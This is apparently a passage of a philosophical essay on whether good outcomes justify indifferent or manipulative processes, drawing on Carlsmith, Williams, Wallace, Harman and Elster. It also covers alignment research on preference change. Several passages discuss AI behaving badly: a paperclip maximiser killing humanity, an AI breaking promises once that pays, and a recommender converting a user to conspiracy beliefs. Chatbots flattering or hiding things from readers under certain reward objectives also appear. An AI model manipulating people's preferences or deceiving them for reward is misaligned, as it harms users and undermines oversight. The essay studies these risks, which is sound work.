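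More knowledge would correct the caveman's mistake, so his initial standard might well endorse the town. We could make no similar discovery about a paperclip. But the man who expected his descendants to be ridiculous had a fair point about them, since nobody knows whether minds running on computers would keep the values that evolution gave their ancestors. If they didn't, the initial standard might condemn their future too, but that wouldn't make the paperclips any better.

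### Respect without approval

Carlsmith distinguishes respecting what others want from liking what they achieve. He imagines a sect called the humans-who-like-paperclips, which appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, obey the law and spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their garages. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

Suppose the members of the sect are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They gradually come to own most of what there is, without cheating or threatening anybody. The rest of humanity keeps plenty of room to live as it likes, and the sect turns most of the galaxies into paperclips.

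Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different disaster from a machine killing everyone. People who fear the paperclip maximiser usually fear that it will kill them, take what is theirs, and use the galaxies for something worthless. The sect does only the last of these. A liberal has clear grounds for using force against a murderer, but much weaker grounds for using it against a neighbour who puts a lot of land to dull use.

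The sect has what Carlsmith calls niceness, which the maximiser lacks. A nice agent gives the preferences of others some weight for their own sake, without having to adopt them. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, and was strong enough to take it over, should mostly leave it alone, even if he much preferred joy to paperclips. A total utilitarian with enough power would be less accommodating, because the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure if used differently.

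So a person can believe both that it would be wrong to stop the sect and that what the sect makes is worthless, because respect for the sect doesn't vindicate its galaxies. Carlsmith is willing to respect sophisticated agents that may not be conscious, partly because aliens with a different idea of what matters in a mind might otherwise dismiss us. But even this view gives respect to agents, so it doesn't extend to paperclips.

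Respect might still change whose values set the standard. Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity's extrapolated volition includes only human beings. Carlsmith thinks it should plausibly also include any AIs whose interests matter and who already exist when someone carries out the procedure. The initial standard would then include their idealised values along with ours. If some of them loved paperclips, a future with some paperclips would be better by that standard, though people would value paperclips no more than before.

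In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Wei Dai objected that people should keep control for now, since they could always share the universe later. If they gave most of it away now, their descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is right, but no longer have most of the universe. Carlsmith replied that a team of programmers could use the same reasoning to exclude the rest of humanity. Wei Dai answered that excluding other people would cause a lot of conflict, and that small groups have a bad record of solving moral questions alone.

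Respect of this kind may not survive among very powerful agents. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on *Being nicer than Clippy*, noted that people cooperate partly because they need allies, while an AI might make copies of itself instead. It could also keep its promises for years and break them as soon as doing so benefited it.

If respect does survive, how many paperclips a maximiser should get is still an open question. One commenter suggested giving each agent the influence it would have had if nobody had seized power by unfair means. A maximiser that could have killed everyone would then receive some paperclips, but no more than if it had been harmless.

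## Whether a good result justifies how it was reached

Carlsmith's paperclip sect could buy a galaxy and fill it with clips, and a maximiser could produce an identical galaxy by killing the people who lived there. Anyone who thinks the second case is worse is judging the history as well as the outcome, which step 2 of the four-step argument doesn't allow.

### Two worlds alike at the end

Paperclips are a poor test of step 2, since hardly anyone wants either galaxy. Suppose instead that a happy town stands in a valley in the year 2200. In one history, the first settlers found the valley empty. In the other, they killed the people who lived there, burned the bodies and the records, and told their children that the valley had been empty. By 2200 nobody remembers the killings, and the two towns are identical. Most people would still much prefer the first history.

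A defender of step 2 can reply that the towns are equally good, and that the second world is worse only because it also contains a massacre. If *H* is the value of the history and *E* the value of how things end up, the world as a whole is worth

W = H + E

The massacre lowers H and leaves E alone. Someone can then endorse the town and still condemn the world that contains it.

Consent is harder to fit into this sum. Imagine two men who each have one kidney and remember giving the other to a sister. The first man did. Surgeons stole the second man's kidney while he was unconscious and gave him a false memory of agreeing. The two men now have matching bodies and minds, but the second is proud of a gift he never made, and somebody owes him an apology. These facts about his present situation depend on his past. If they matter, E is not independent of H. A hedonist will say they don't matter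 because the man feels no different, but someone who thinks a life should be in contact with reality will disagree.

So step 2 is a claim about what people value, and it may be false of many of them. Step 1 leaves the verdict to whatever our values endorse on reflection, and some of those values seem to be about history. We can repair the argument by letting *x* in V(*m₀*, *x*) stand for a whole history instead of a final state. Nobody knows everything we would conclude about whole histories on reflection either, so step 4 still follows. But the repair doesn't help justify the paperclip universe, whose history includes the killing of everyone on Earth. It also makes natural selection look worse, because its history includes hundreds of millions of years of animals in pain.

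People can value a thing without endorsing its history. Williams once suggested that anyone who values Venice or Newton's science is under pressure to endorse every dreadful event that was necessary for it. Wallace (2016) disagrees in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*. He thinks a visitor can admire Venice and remain deeply ambivalent about the society that built it. Wallace seems right, and this is the part of step 2 worth keeping.

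We also sometimes endorse an event only on the assumption that something bad had already happened. If firefighters rescue your children, you are glad of the rescue, but you would rather there had been no fire. Wallace calls this *conditional affirmation*. Niko Kolodny, one of his critics, suggests that you really affirm your children's lives, which depended on there being either no fire or a fire and a rescue. Wallace answers that this doesn't fit every case. Someone can be glad to have taken an umbrella, given that it rained, without a view on whether it should have rained.

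The same structure could apply to a future that a machine has taken over. Suppose the machine kills everyone, and its successors then build a civilisation with friendships and music. A person might prefer this to a world full of paperclips, given that the killing has happened, and still wish the machine had never existed. This preference is a kind of endorsement, but it doesn't extend to the whole history.

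### Gauguin's success

Some philosophers have thought that a good result can justify the decision that led to it. The standard example comes from Williams's 1976 paper "Moral Luck". His Gauguin, a simplified version of the painter, abandons his wife and children and goes to Tahiti to develop his art. He cares about his family and cannot know in advance whether he has the talent to become a great painter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams's conclusion that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

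Williams was arguing against a view of morality that he associated with Kant. On that view, moral requirements apply to everyone whatever their aims, and everyone can meet them, so whether a person has met them can't depend on luck. Williams thought people found this consoling because the rest of life is unfair.

He didn't think that every kind of luck affects justification. As Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Williams distinguishes two ways in which Gauguin could fail:

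- *Extrinsic failure:* his ship sinks on the way to Tahiti, so his talent is never put to the test. He has no justification, but nothing has shown that he was wrong to go.
- *Intrinsic failure:* he arrives, paints for years, and turns out not to be good enough. In this case he was wrong to go.

Even success gives Gauguin only a basis for thinking that he was justified. His family can go on complaining, and Williams says that nobody can demand that they accept the justification.

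Williams denies that he is saying the paintings are worth more than the family's suffering, though it would be natural to read him that way. Lang gives two further reasons to doubt this reading. If only the paintings counted, it wouldn't matter whether a shipwreck or a lack of talent had prevented them. The reading also doesn't fit Williams's other example, Anna Karenina, who leaves her family for Vronsky. Williams implies that she too might have had a justification if the relationship had worked out, though it would have produced no art.

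Lang's best reconstruction is that success changes Gauguin. By the time he looks back, he has built his life around his paintings, so he can't wish, all things considered, that he had stayed in Paris. He may still be sorry about what his family suffered.

Lang objects that a change of outlook can come too easily. He imagines another Gauguin who achieves very little as a painter. At first this man regrets leaving, but later he comes to feel that the attempt was worthwhile whatever came of it. Since his outlook has changed and his regret has gone, the reconstruction seems to justify him too. To exclude him, Williams would need to say which changes of outlook count, and Lang thinks Williams doesn't say enough to settle this. Anyone who relies on reflection to vindicate an outcome has much the same problem in deciding which paths of reflection to allow.

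### The missed flight and the young mother

Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport but doesn't turn up. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. You can hardly wish that your friend had kept the promise. But in Wallace's view, as Thomas Nagel reports it in the London Review of Books, your friend still shouldn't have broken it. You would also still have reason not to rely on that friend for your next trip.

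Wallace thinks Williams confused two questions. One is whether a decision was justified, which depends on the reasons the person had at the time. The other is whether anyone can now regret it. In *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016), a summary of his 2013 book, he defines "all-in regret" as a preference that the past had been different, strong enough that you would change it if you could. Affirmation is the preference that it had not been different. Nobody can have both attitudes to the same thing at once.

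His main example is a girl who decides to have a child while she is still too young to look after it properly. According to Harman (2009), who also discusses the case in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Parfit (1984) had briefly remarked that it can be reasonable for such a mother not to regret conceiving, though things would have been better if she had waited. She loves her daughter, who would never have existed if she had waited, so she can't wish that she had made the other choice.

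Wallace argues that if you are unconditionally attached to a person, you are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist. He calls this the *affirmation dynamic*. The mother is therefore committed to affirming her decision, but Wallace thinks this does nothing to justify it. There were good reasons against having a child at that age, and she acted against them.

The lorry driver in Williams's paper shows that someone can also regret a justified action. Through no fault of his own, he runs over and kills a child. He was justified in driving that day, but he will wish for the rest of his life that he hadn't driven. Neither he nor the mother, who doesn't regret her unjustified decision, could find out whether they had acted well by asking how they feel about it now.

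Wallace treats Gauguin somewhat differently from the mother. In her case, the person with the strongest complaint is the daughter, who had a claim to proper care. But the daughter is glad to be alive, so her complaint no longer gives either of them a reason to wish the decision undone. Gauguin's wife and children existed before he left, and he wronged them by leaving. Their complaint doesn't depend on how good his paintings are. Wallace therefore thinks Gauguin should be deeply ambivalent about his life.

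Suppose a couple met in a refugee camp during a pointless war, and you love one of their great-grandchildren. That person would not exist without the war, so under the affirmation dynamic your love seems to commit you to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this and concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming atrocities. He calls this a modest form of nihilism, because nothing could make an atrocity worthy of affirmation.

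Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a "statute of limitations" on how far back our affirmations reach. Another critic, Bernard Reginster, suggests that you could wish the couple had met in some other way. Wallace agrees, but he thinks this wish doesn't replace your attitude to the choices people really had, since the young mother, for example, had no realistic way of having the same child later. He admits he has no argument against someone who affirms the people they love and takes no view about how those people came to exist, but he thinks few of us are so detached.

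If loving a person commits us to affirming even a war, as the extreme version of Wallace's view holds, that commitment is very poor evidence that what we affirm was good. If Nagel is right that the commitment does not extend to the distant events that produced people alive today, our attachment to those people is no evidence of whether those events were good. On either view, we cannot infer from loving our children that natural selection, an indifferent process, was good.

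### Can Wallace keep both claims?

Some critics think Wallace can't combine his account of attachment with his account of justification. Corbí, in *Justification, Attachments and Regret*, argues that on the first account, the right attitude to the past depends on a person's present standpoint, while on the second, a decision's justification is the same from every standpoint.

Wallace says that only Gauguin's family, the people he wronged, can withdraw their complaint. Corbí thinks that, if this privilege means anything, an outsider can't work out for them whether they should withdraw it. They have to decide from their own position, and Corbí denies that this makes their choice arbitrary. It may feel to them like recognising something they must do.

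Corbí supports this with Primo Levi's account of the shame he felt after surviving Auschwitz. Levi thought that, rationally, he had little to be ashamed of, since prisoners had almost no freedom to act otherwise. Yet he could never dismiss the shame, and he devoted much of his later life to writing about the camps. He also resented outsiders who presumed to judge the survivors. Corbí concludes that Levi could properly regard some of his own actions as shameful even though nobody else was entitled to. If that is correct, the answer to "was this justified?" can depend on who is asking. Wallace must then either accept this or grant our attachments less authority than he does.

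The Levi case is powerful, but it seems too unlike Gauguin's to settle the dispute, because Levi had hardly any choice in the camp and Gauguin had a great deal in Paris. The family could also have the last word on whether to forgive Gauguin without having it on whether he acted wrongly. Forgiving your friend for the missed lift doesn't mean it was fine to break the promise.

Corbí has a better point about what it means to wrong someone. Wallace argues that the family's complaint makes sense only if Gauguin's decision was unjustified. But in some dilemmas a person will wrong somebody whatever they do. A doctor who has promised the last dose of a drug to two patients must break one of the promises, and her choice may still be justified. So the fact that Gauguin wronged his family doesn't by itself prove that his decision was unjustified, and Wallace needs a further argument about how strong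 the family's claims were.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a different conflict, over what Gauguin ought to feel. If the wrong he did is only one consideration among several, Wallace's view is close to Williams's. If it supports a final verdict of its own, Gauguin has two final verdicts that call for opposite attitudes. Wallace could say that the final verdict is ambivalence, but he has defined affirmation as wholehearted, and nobody can be wholeheartedly ambivalent. This is a problem for his account of feelings, but less of one for the simpler claim that the friend who broke his promise was wrong to do so, because that claim doesn't depend on any theory of regret.

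### "I'll be glad I did it"

Before making a choice, a person might also predict that she will be glad of it and treat this as a reason to make it. Harman thinks this is often good reasoning. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work.

But a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this prediction is correct and that her future gladness will be perfectly reasonable. It still doesn't follow that she should have a baby now.

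To find the mistake, Harman states a principle that seems to lie behind both pieces of reasoning, which she calls *Reflection for Desires*:

- If you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something to be true,
- and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to evaluate them,
- then you should prefer it to be true now.

The matching principle for beliefs is quite plausible. Suppose you know that tomorrow you will have at least as much evidence as you have today, and will reasonably think a bridge is 80% likely to be unsafe. Then you should probably think so today. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days.

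Harman argues that preferences are different because whom we love changes over time. Once the girl has a child, it is reasonable for her to prefer that this child exists, even if she knows her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason. When her preference changes, she has learned nothing new about whether it is wise to become a mother at fourteen. Harman also rejects the weaker principle that future gladness shows only that a choice is *reasonable*. That principle would make it reasonable for the girl to conceive now, which Harman thinks is plainly false.

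Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help, because the worse decision can produce the stronger feeling. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and can only just manage. A fifth child would make all of them considerably worse off. If Mary doesn't have another child, she will be mildly pleased to have been sensible, but if she does, she will find the thought of that child never existing unbearable.

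Harman concludes that future gladness about a choice is a good but defeasible reason to think the choice is right. The reason holds in the example of finishing the paper because finishing it is better, which is why she will be glad. The reason fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence. It also fails if the gladness would come from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

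### Glad either way

Howard thinks Harman still gives too much weight to a single prediction of gladness. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) argues that such a prediction never shows on its own that a choice is right, and that one has to compare the attitudes people would have in each possible future.

Howard develops Harman's example of a deaf baby named Stevie, whose mother can choose to give him cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve and help deaf people perceive speech. If his mother decides against the implants, Stevie will probably grow up with deaf friends and a deaf culture that he values, and both of them will be glad of her decision. If she chooses the implants, he will grow up with a different life that he also values, and they will be glad of that. Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf and that the mother should therefore choose the implants. Howard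 doesn't accept that assumption. She argues that the family's gladness can't settle the question, because they would be glad either way.

Comparing futures gives a clearer answer in some cases than in others:

| Choice | If the person does it | If the person doesn't | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regretful | Working |
| Give Stevie implants | Glad | Glad | Neither option |
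| Go to school, for a boy who is never content | Regretful | Regretful | Neither option |
| Break a boy's legs so that he will walk like a clown | Glad, perhaps because he has few options left | Glad, with his options intact | Leaving his legs alone |

The boy who is never content is Milo, from the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*. The clown comes from a supposedly true story about an old performer who blessed his father's memory for breaking his legs. Howard holds that one option may still be wrong even when people would be glad of either, and the mother still has to consider other things, such as Stevie's welfare and what implants would mean for the deaf community.

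Howard also separates being pleased with a result from endorsing the decision that produced it. If a father takes his child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it, the child can welcome the money and still think the father should never have gambled with it.

### When the process is indifferent

Bostrom's programmers would be in the same position as that father if their blunder happened to produce a wonderful world. Suppose that starting a process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a civilisation worth 100 times what humanity would otherwise achieve, and otherwise leads to a dead universe worth nothing. Its expected value is 100/1,000, or a tenth of what people would be giving up. If the good outcome happened, an enormous number of happy beings might be grateful for the decision, but it would still have been a terrible one.

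If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected value would be twice what people gave up. Someone who cares only about expected value would then call the decision justified, and would have to say the same if the universe ended up dead. Others would object that the people who stood to die never agreed to the gamble. In both versions, the result doesn't affect whether it was reasonable to start.

Even Williams's view would probably not justify what the programmers did. Gauguin set out to make great paintings, and his success would show that he had been right about his talent. The programmers were trying to do something else, so a good world would show only that their project had gone wrong in a lucky way.

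They would also have nobody to release them from blame. The young mother's daughter can say that she has no complaint, and Gauguin's wife could in principle forgive him. But if the process has killed everyone who was alive when it began, the people it wronged can't do either. The world's new inhabitants can say they are glad to exist, but they can't withdraw someone else's complaint.

Their gladness is also weak evidence that this future was better than the alternative. If the programmers had been more careful, human descendants might have existed instead and been just as glad. Howard's comparison works best when the same person would exist in both futures, as Stevie would. Here the two futures have different inhabitants, and we can't ask those who would have lived in the other one.

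People can be glad or horrified that natural selection happened, as they can be about a flood, but nobody chose it, so it needs no justification.

Even if we are reasonably glad that natural selection ran its course, and there is nothing special about our case, that doesn't make it reasonable to start another indifferent process. Harman rejects a similar argument about deafness, which moves from deaf adults' reasonable gladness that nobody cured them to the conclusion that nobody should cure deaf babies. Her reason is that a preference that is reasonable once people's lives have taken a certain shape need not have been reasonable beforehand. The argument about natural selection fails for the same reason. We love particular people who exist because of it, but we don't yet love anyone who would come from the next process.

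Suppose someone wants to send microbes to a lifeless planet, hoping that minds will evolve there in a few billion years. She can't defend the plan by saying that evolution on Earth needed no justification, because this time she would be choosing to start it. She would have to consider how likely minds are to appear, what else people might do with the planet, and how many animals would suffer there in the meantime.

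## Endorsement that the process itself produces

If minds did evolve on that planet, they would probably approve of much of what had made them, because the same conditions would have shaped what they approve of. The survivors whom a machine has taught to love paperclips are in a similar position, though the process that shaped them was much shorter. In both cases the process produces both the outcome and those who judge it.

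A version of this problem arises in economics. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. A customer's satisfaction is then no longer independent evidence that the product was good for her.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form unintentionally because something else is out of reach. If a farmer now fences off the vine, the fox loses nothing he wants, so anyone who measures welfare by how far people get what they want must say the fence did him no harm.

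Elster contrasted the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have, as the Stoics recommended. She may end up as contented as the fox, so Elster distinguished them by how their preferences arose, since she chose hers and the fox's formed without his awareness.

Martha Nussbaum gives a real case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. They had known nothing else, and apparently had once felt no anger about it. Then a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, and they began demanding water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme made them less satisfied with their circumstances, so an official who judged it by their satisfaction would have cancelled it.

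Nobody had planned the women's earlier contentment, so approval can come from an indifferent process as well as from a manipulator. Nussbaum's remedy is a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, even if they don't ask for them. But whoever writes the list has also adapted to their circumstances, even if they grew up in comfort.

### Consent that comes afterwards

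In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the idea into a general account, based on actual consent, of when people may coerce others for their own good. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out Carter's condition that the person must consent beforehand, or must afterwards either consent or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

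John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge fits this condition well. A man is about to step onto the bridge, there is no time to warn him, and an officer seizes him. Once the man learns that the bridge is unsafe, he will almost certainly not object to having been seized.

Brainwashing is a problem for the view that later endorsement can vindicate an outcome. A mad scientist could abduct people and then treat them so that they consented to the abduction. If later consent were enough, he could justify almost anything he did to people by brainwashing them thoroughly enough.

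In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tries to show that people can consent to an act after it is done. He first distinguishes consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. When you find out, you can be glad he threw it and still make him pay for it. Consent, in Chwang's sense, means that you don't mind what was done and so give up your right to complain. Being glad of an act because you love someone who would not otherwise exist isn't consent either.

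Chwang then points out that brainwashing could just as easily produce consent beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. In his view, consent has no force, whether given before or after the act, if its cause bypasses the person's reasoning. Unlike the scientist's victims, the man at the bridge uses his reason when he decides not to complain.

This is a good reply, but Chwang then needs an account of which causes bypass reason, and he admits that his own is vague. He suggests that a person's opinion before brainwashing surely counts for more than her opinion afterwards. That doesn't help with children, who had no earlier opinion. Cult members raise their children to accept the cult's restrictions, and ordinary parents also teach the values by which their children later judge them.

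An adult's opinions can be hard to rank as well. Chwang imagines a creature who likes wearing his red hat. During the only five minutes of unusual clarity in his life, he decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let him wear it again. Chwang has no firm view about whether to obey. An idealised self is hypothetical, but otherwise it has much the same claim to authority as the creature in those five minutes.

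Later consent doesn't seem necessary for justification either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns his rescue from the bridge. His complaint makes it wrong to stop him again, but the first rescue was still justified if the rescuer didn't know he would object.

### The conditioners

C. S. Lewis considered an extreme case of the problem in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined an age in the distant future that had gained complete control over human nature. A small group, the "conditioners", would decide what everyone born later would value. He thought later people would be weaker as a result, however wonderful their machines, because the conditioners would have already decided how they would use those machines.

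Lewis knew that teachers have always tried to shape their pupils. As Carlsmith explains, Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and thought that good teachers were subject to it themselves. A Roman father who believes that it is sweet to die for one's country, and tells his son so, is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If he says it only because patriotic sons are useful, he is conditioning the boy. Lewis compared the sincere teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioner to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

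Sincerity can't be the whole difference between a teacher and a conditioner, because the parents in Chwang's cult may believe every word they teach. Lewis could answer that what they teach is false, but then a teacher's authority comes from the truth of the lesson. People who disagree about what is true will therefore disagree about who is a conditioner.

Carlsmith thinks someone who denies objective value faces a difficulty here. She could limit herself to showing people what follows from values they already have, but a young child may have no settled values to consult. Parents deciding whether to teach their daughter to share might ask whether she already has values, like Ayn Rand's, that would lead her to despise sharing on reflection, and there may be no answer. Carlsmith describes the child as partly clay, and thinks adults are too, since friends and lovers keep changing each other's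 values.

He nevertheless rejects Lewis's conclusion that without the Tao all such influence is tyranny. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a woman who loves only paperclips, and you divert it to another button that will create a man who loves joy. You have changed who will exist, but you haven't forcibly altered the brain of anyone who already does. The man's values have a cause, as everyone's do, and he can act on them as freely as anyone else.

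This seems right about tyranny, but it doesn't make the man's approval any better as evidence. Before you touched the boulder, you knew that he would approve of your choice and that the woman would have approved of the opposite one.

### Three options

We can't tell teaching from manipulation by when a judgement is made. Suppose, for example, that Nadia has no special interest in music or paperclips and can spend the coming years in one of three ways.

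Under option A, she carries on as she is. Option B is a course of drugs and hypnosis from a firm that needs cheap paperclip sorters. She would come to love paperclips above everything, lose interest in her friends and sort happily all day. Option C is a serious musical education, with a lot of dull practice and fewer evenings out. Each year of these lives gets a score by the values she has now, and another by the values that the option would give her:

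| Option | Score by present values | Score by the values it produces |
|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 6 | 6 |
| B: the treatment | 1 | 10 |
| C: the music | 5 | 9 |

Judging by the later values picks B, while judging by the present values picks A and rejects C by a single point, even though many people would welcome the way C changes her. Neither rule depends on how the change came about.

Averaging the two scores looks better, since it gives C 7, A 6 and B 5.5, but it can still favor an option because that option gives Nadia values that are easy to satisfy. A stronger treatment that raised B's later score from 10 to 14 would put B first, with an average of 7.5. It is also unclear whether a 10 from the sorter can be compared with a 6 from the present Nadia, since they may be like two strangers who use different scales.

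### Eight rules for a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions has one fixed reward function, which scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. If an action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, a person in cognitive state θ scores that step as

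R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*)

The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so two versions of one person may score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is best by the scores of every version that the person could become. They say that a policy influences someone if it makes θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

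In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now wants the system never to show him any, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. Bob scores the first exposure −100 and each later one 100, so the total after three exposures is 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

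Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to Nadia, with A as doing nothing and her values changing after the first year, they choose as follows:

| Objective | How it scores an option | Choice for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year by her preferences in that year | C over two to four years, B over six or more |
| Final reward | Every year by her preferences at the end | B |
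| Initial reward | Every year by her preferences at the start | A |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had if left alone | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | A |
| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, looking one year ahead | A |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
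| ParetoUD | Allows only what every version of her finds at least as good as inaction, then picks an option that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another | A |

The first row shows why planning further ahead can encourage manipulation. With *n* years after the first, A scores 6 + 6*n*, C scores 5 + 9*n* and B scores 1 + 10*n*. The treatment's bad first year happens only once but its advantage returns every year, so B ties with C when *n* is 4 and pulls ahead after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one possible change that can't be undone. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the long-run average score after it is higher than the best average without it.

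Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that optimizes only for the next step may offer clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the user's trust.

Final reward is more dangerous still. It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because it counts only the score Bob gives once he believes. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot may then do well by flattering its readers or hiding something from them.

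Optimizing a person's initial reward can trap them, even though it looks like a safe alternative. If Bob starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will steer him back to belief if he begins to doubt. Asking him again later may not free him, because if he has been changed by then, he may ask to stay that way.

Optimizing initial reward doesn't rule out influence either. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it, because it still scores outcomes by his original preferences.

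ParetoUD avoids harming any version of the person, as that version judges harm, but this makes it very restrictive. It rejects Nadia's music lessons because her present self would lose one point a year. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many situations it would permit only inaction, and they conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

They give Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity's extrapolated volition as an example of privileged reward. The initial standard is another example, because it uses Nadia's *idealised* values rather than those behind her present scores. If Nadia understood what musicians hear in a string quartet, she might rate the lessons well above 5. But she may need some musical training to understand this fully, and if her idealisation is allowed to include the training, someone has to explain why it must exclude the treatment.

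### Telling education from manipulation

One proposal is to ask people in advance about the method. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what to want from preferences about how one comes to want it. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes and still refuse hypnosis. Nadia would probably refuse the firm's treatment. But she might approve of learning through practice, and so accept the lessons even though she gives the resulting life only a 5.

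The test gives the right answers for her, but it fails in other cases. A man brought up in a sect may disapprove in advance of reading any outside book, and the test would then preserve the values the sect gave him. A six-year-old about to start the violin has no view in advance, so the test gives no answer. The firm could also get around the test by changing Nadia's attitude to hypnosis before asking her permission.

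Another proposal is to allow only changes that work through reasons. This fits Chwang's reply to the brainwashing objection. It also fits the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The drugs and hypnosis clearly fail this test. Music lessons are a less clear case, because the student comes to love Schubert by imitating and repeating until she hears something she couldn't hear before, not by following an argument. C. S. Lewis himself thought that children need training in their feelings before they are old enough to reason, so a strict version of the test would rule out the methods of the teachers he admired.

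A looser version of the test is whether the change responds to what its object is like. The lessons let Nadia hear more of what is in the music, much as Sobel's careful tasting lets someone respond to the flavours themselves. She learns nothing about paperclips from the treatment, which would have worked as well with staples. This seems the most promising way to tell B from C, because it concerns the process and doesn't rely on anybody's approval.

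The test isn't foolproof. A skilful firm, like the novel that turns its readers into egoists, could influence Nadia without telling her anything false. It could pick true facts about paperclips, present them in whatever order had most effect, and not mention the friends she would lose. So the test has to cover what the firm leaves out as well as what it tells her.

Another proposal is that people should be free to reverse the change. The firm can easily promise this by keeping an antidote available, knowing that the new Nadia won't want it. The musician may be less able to go back, since she can give up playing but probably can't return to hearing music as she once did. Elster thought reversibility counted against a preference. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the vine, he was only adapting to their being out of reach, whereas a preference formed by trying both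 alternatives doesn't vanish when what's available changes.

A stronger version would give Nadia her old values back for a week, with her memories intact, and then ask whether she wanted to go back to sorting. She would probably refuse. This would be a useful check on B, but it again makes her earlier values decisive, and it would also let the sect's member go back to the sect.

The last proposal, exposure, tests whether the new preference survives when the person learns how she acquired it. Franklin and colleagues report the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence damages autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Nadia may laugh and keep playing if she learns that her mother bribed her to practise, but she may be furious if she learns that a firm drugged her to get cheap labour.

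But Nadia may not be angry. Someone who loves paperclips above everything could be grateful to the firm for leading her to them. An honestly labelled treatment would also pass, since there would be nothing to expose. Exposure works best when the manipulation is incomplete and Nadia still has enough of her old values to be angry about it.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and try to limit how they do so. People's preferences change constantly anyway. For example, after choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference at first. So even option A would not leave Nadia exactly as she was.

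In their framework, a system tries to maximise a person's true well-being over a whole course of events, τ, which it can only estimate. Five conditions restrict what it may do on the way. The person's final preferences, θ_T, enter through a condition called *reflective endorsement*:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D measures how strongly the person, looking back at the end, would prefer some available change to what happened, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. The condition rules out a treatment that people regret, but option B passes because it also removes the regret.

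Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this condition alone, so it matters whether the other four would stop the firm.

*Inner coherence* limits the total conflict over time among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Suppose Nadia takes music lessons for four years and is torn between practising and seeing her friends, which adds 0.5 points of conflict a year, or 2 in total. A treatment that took a day to make every part of her want paperclips would add almost none. This condition may therefore favour sudden and complete manipulation over slow education.

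*Epistemic integrity* forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. It would stop a firm that lied about paperclips, but not one that used drugs to create a taste directly, since the drugs need no false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran say that the condition doesn't cover moral disagreement.

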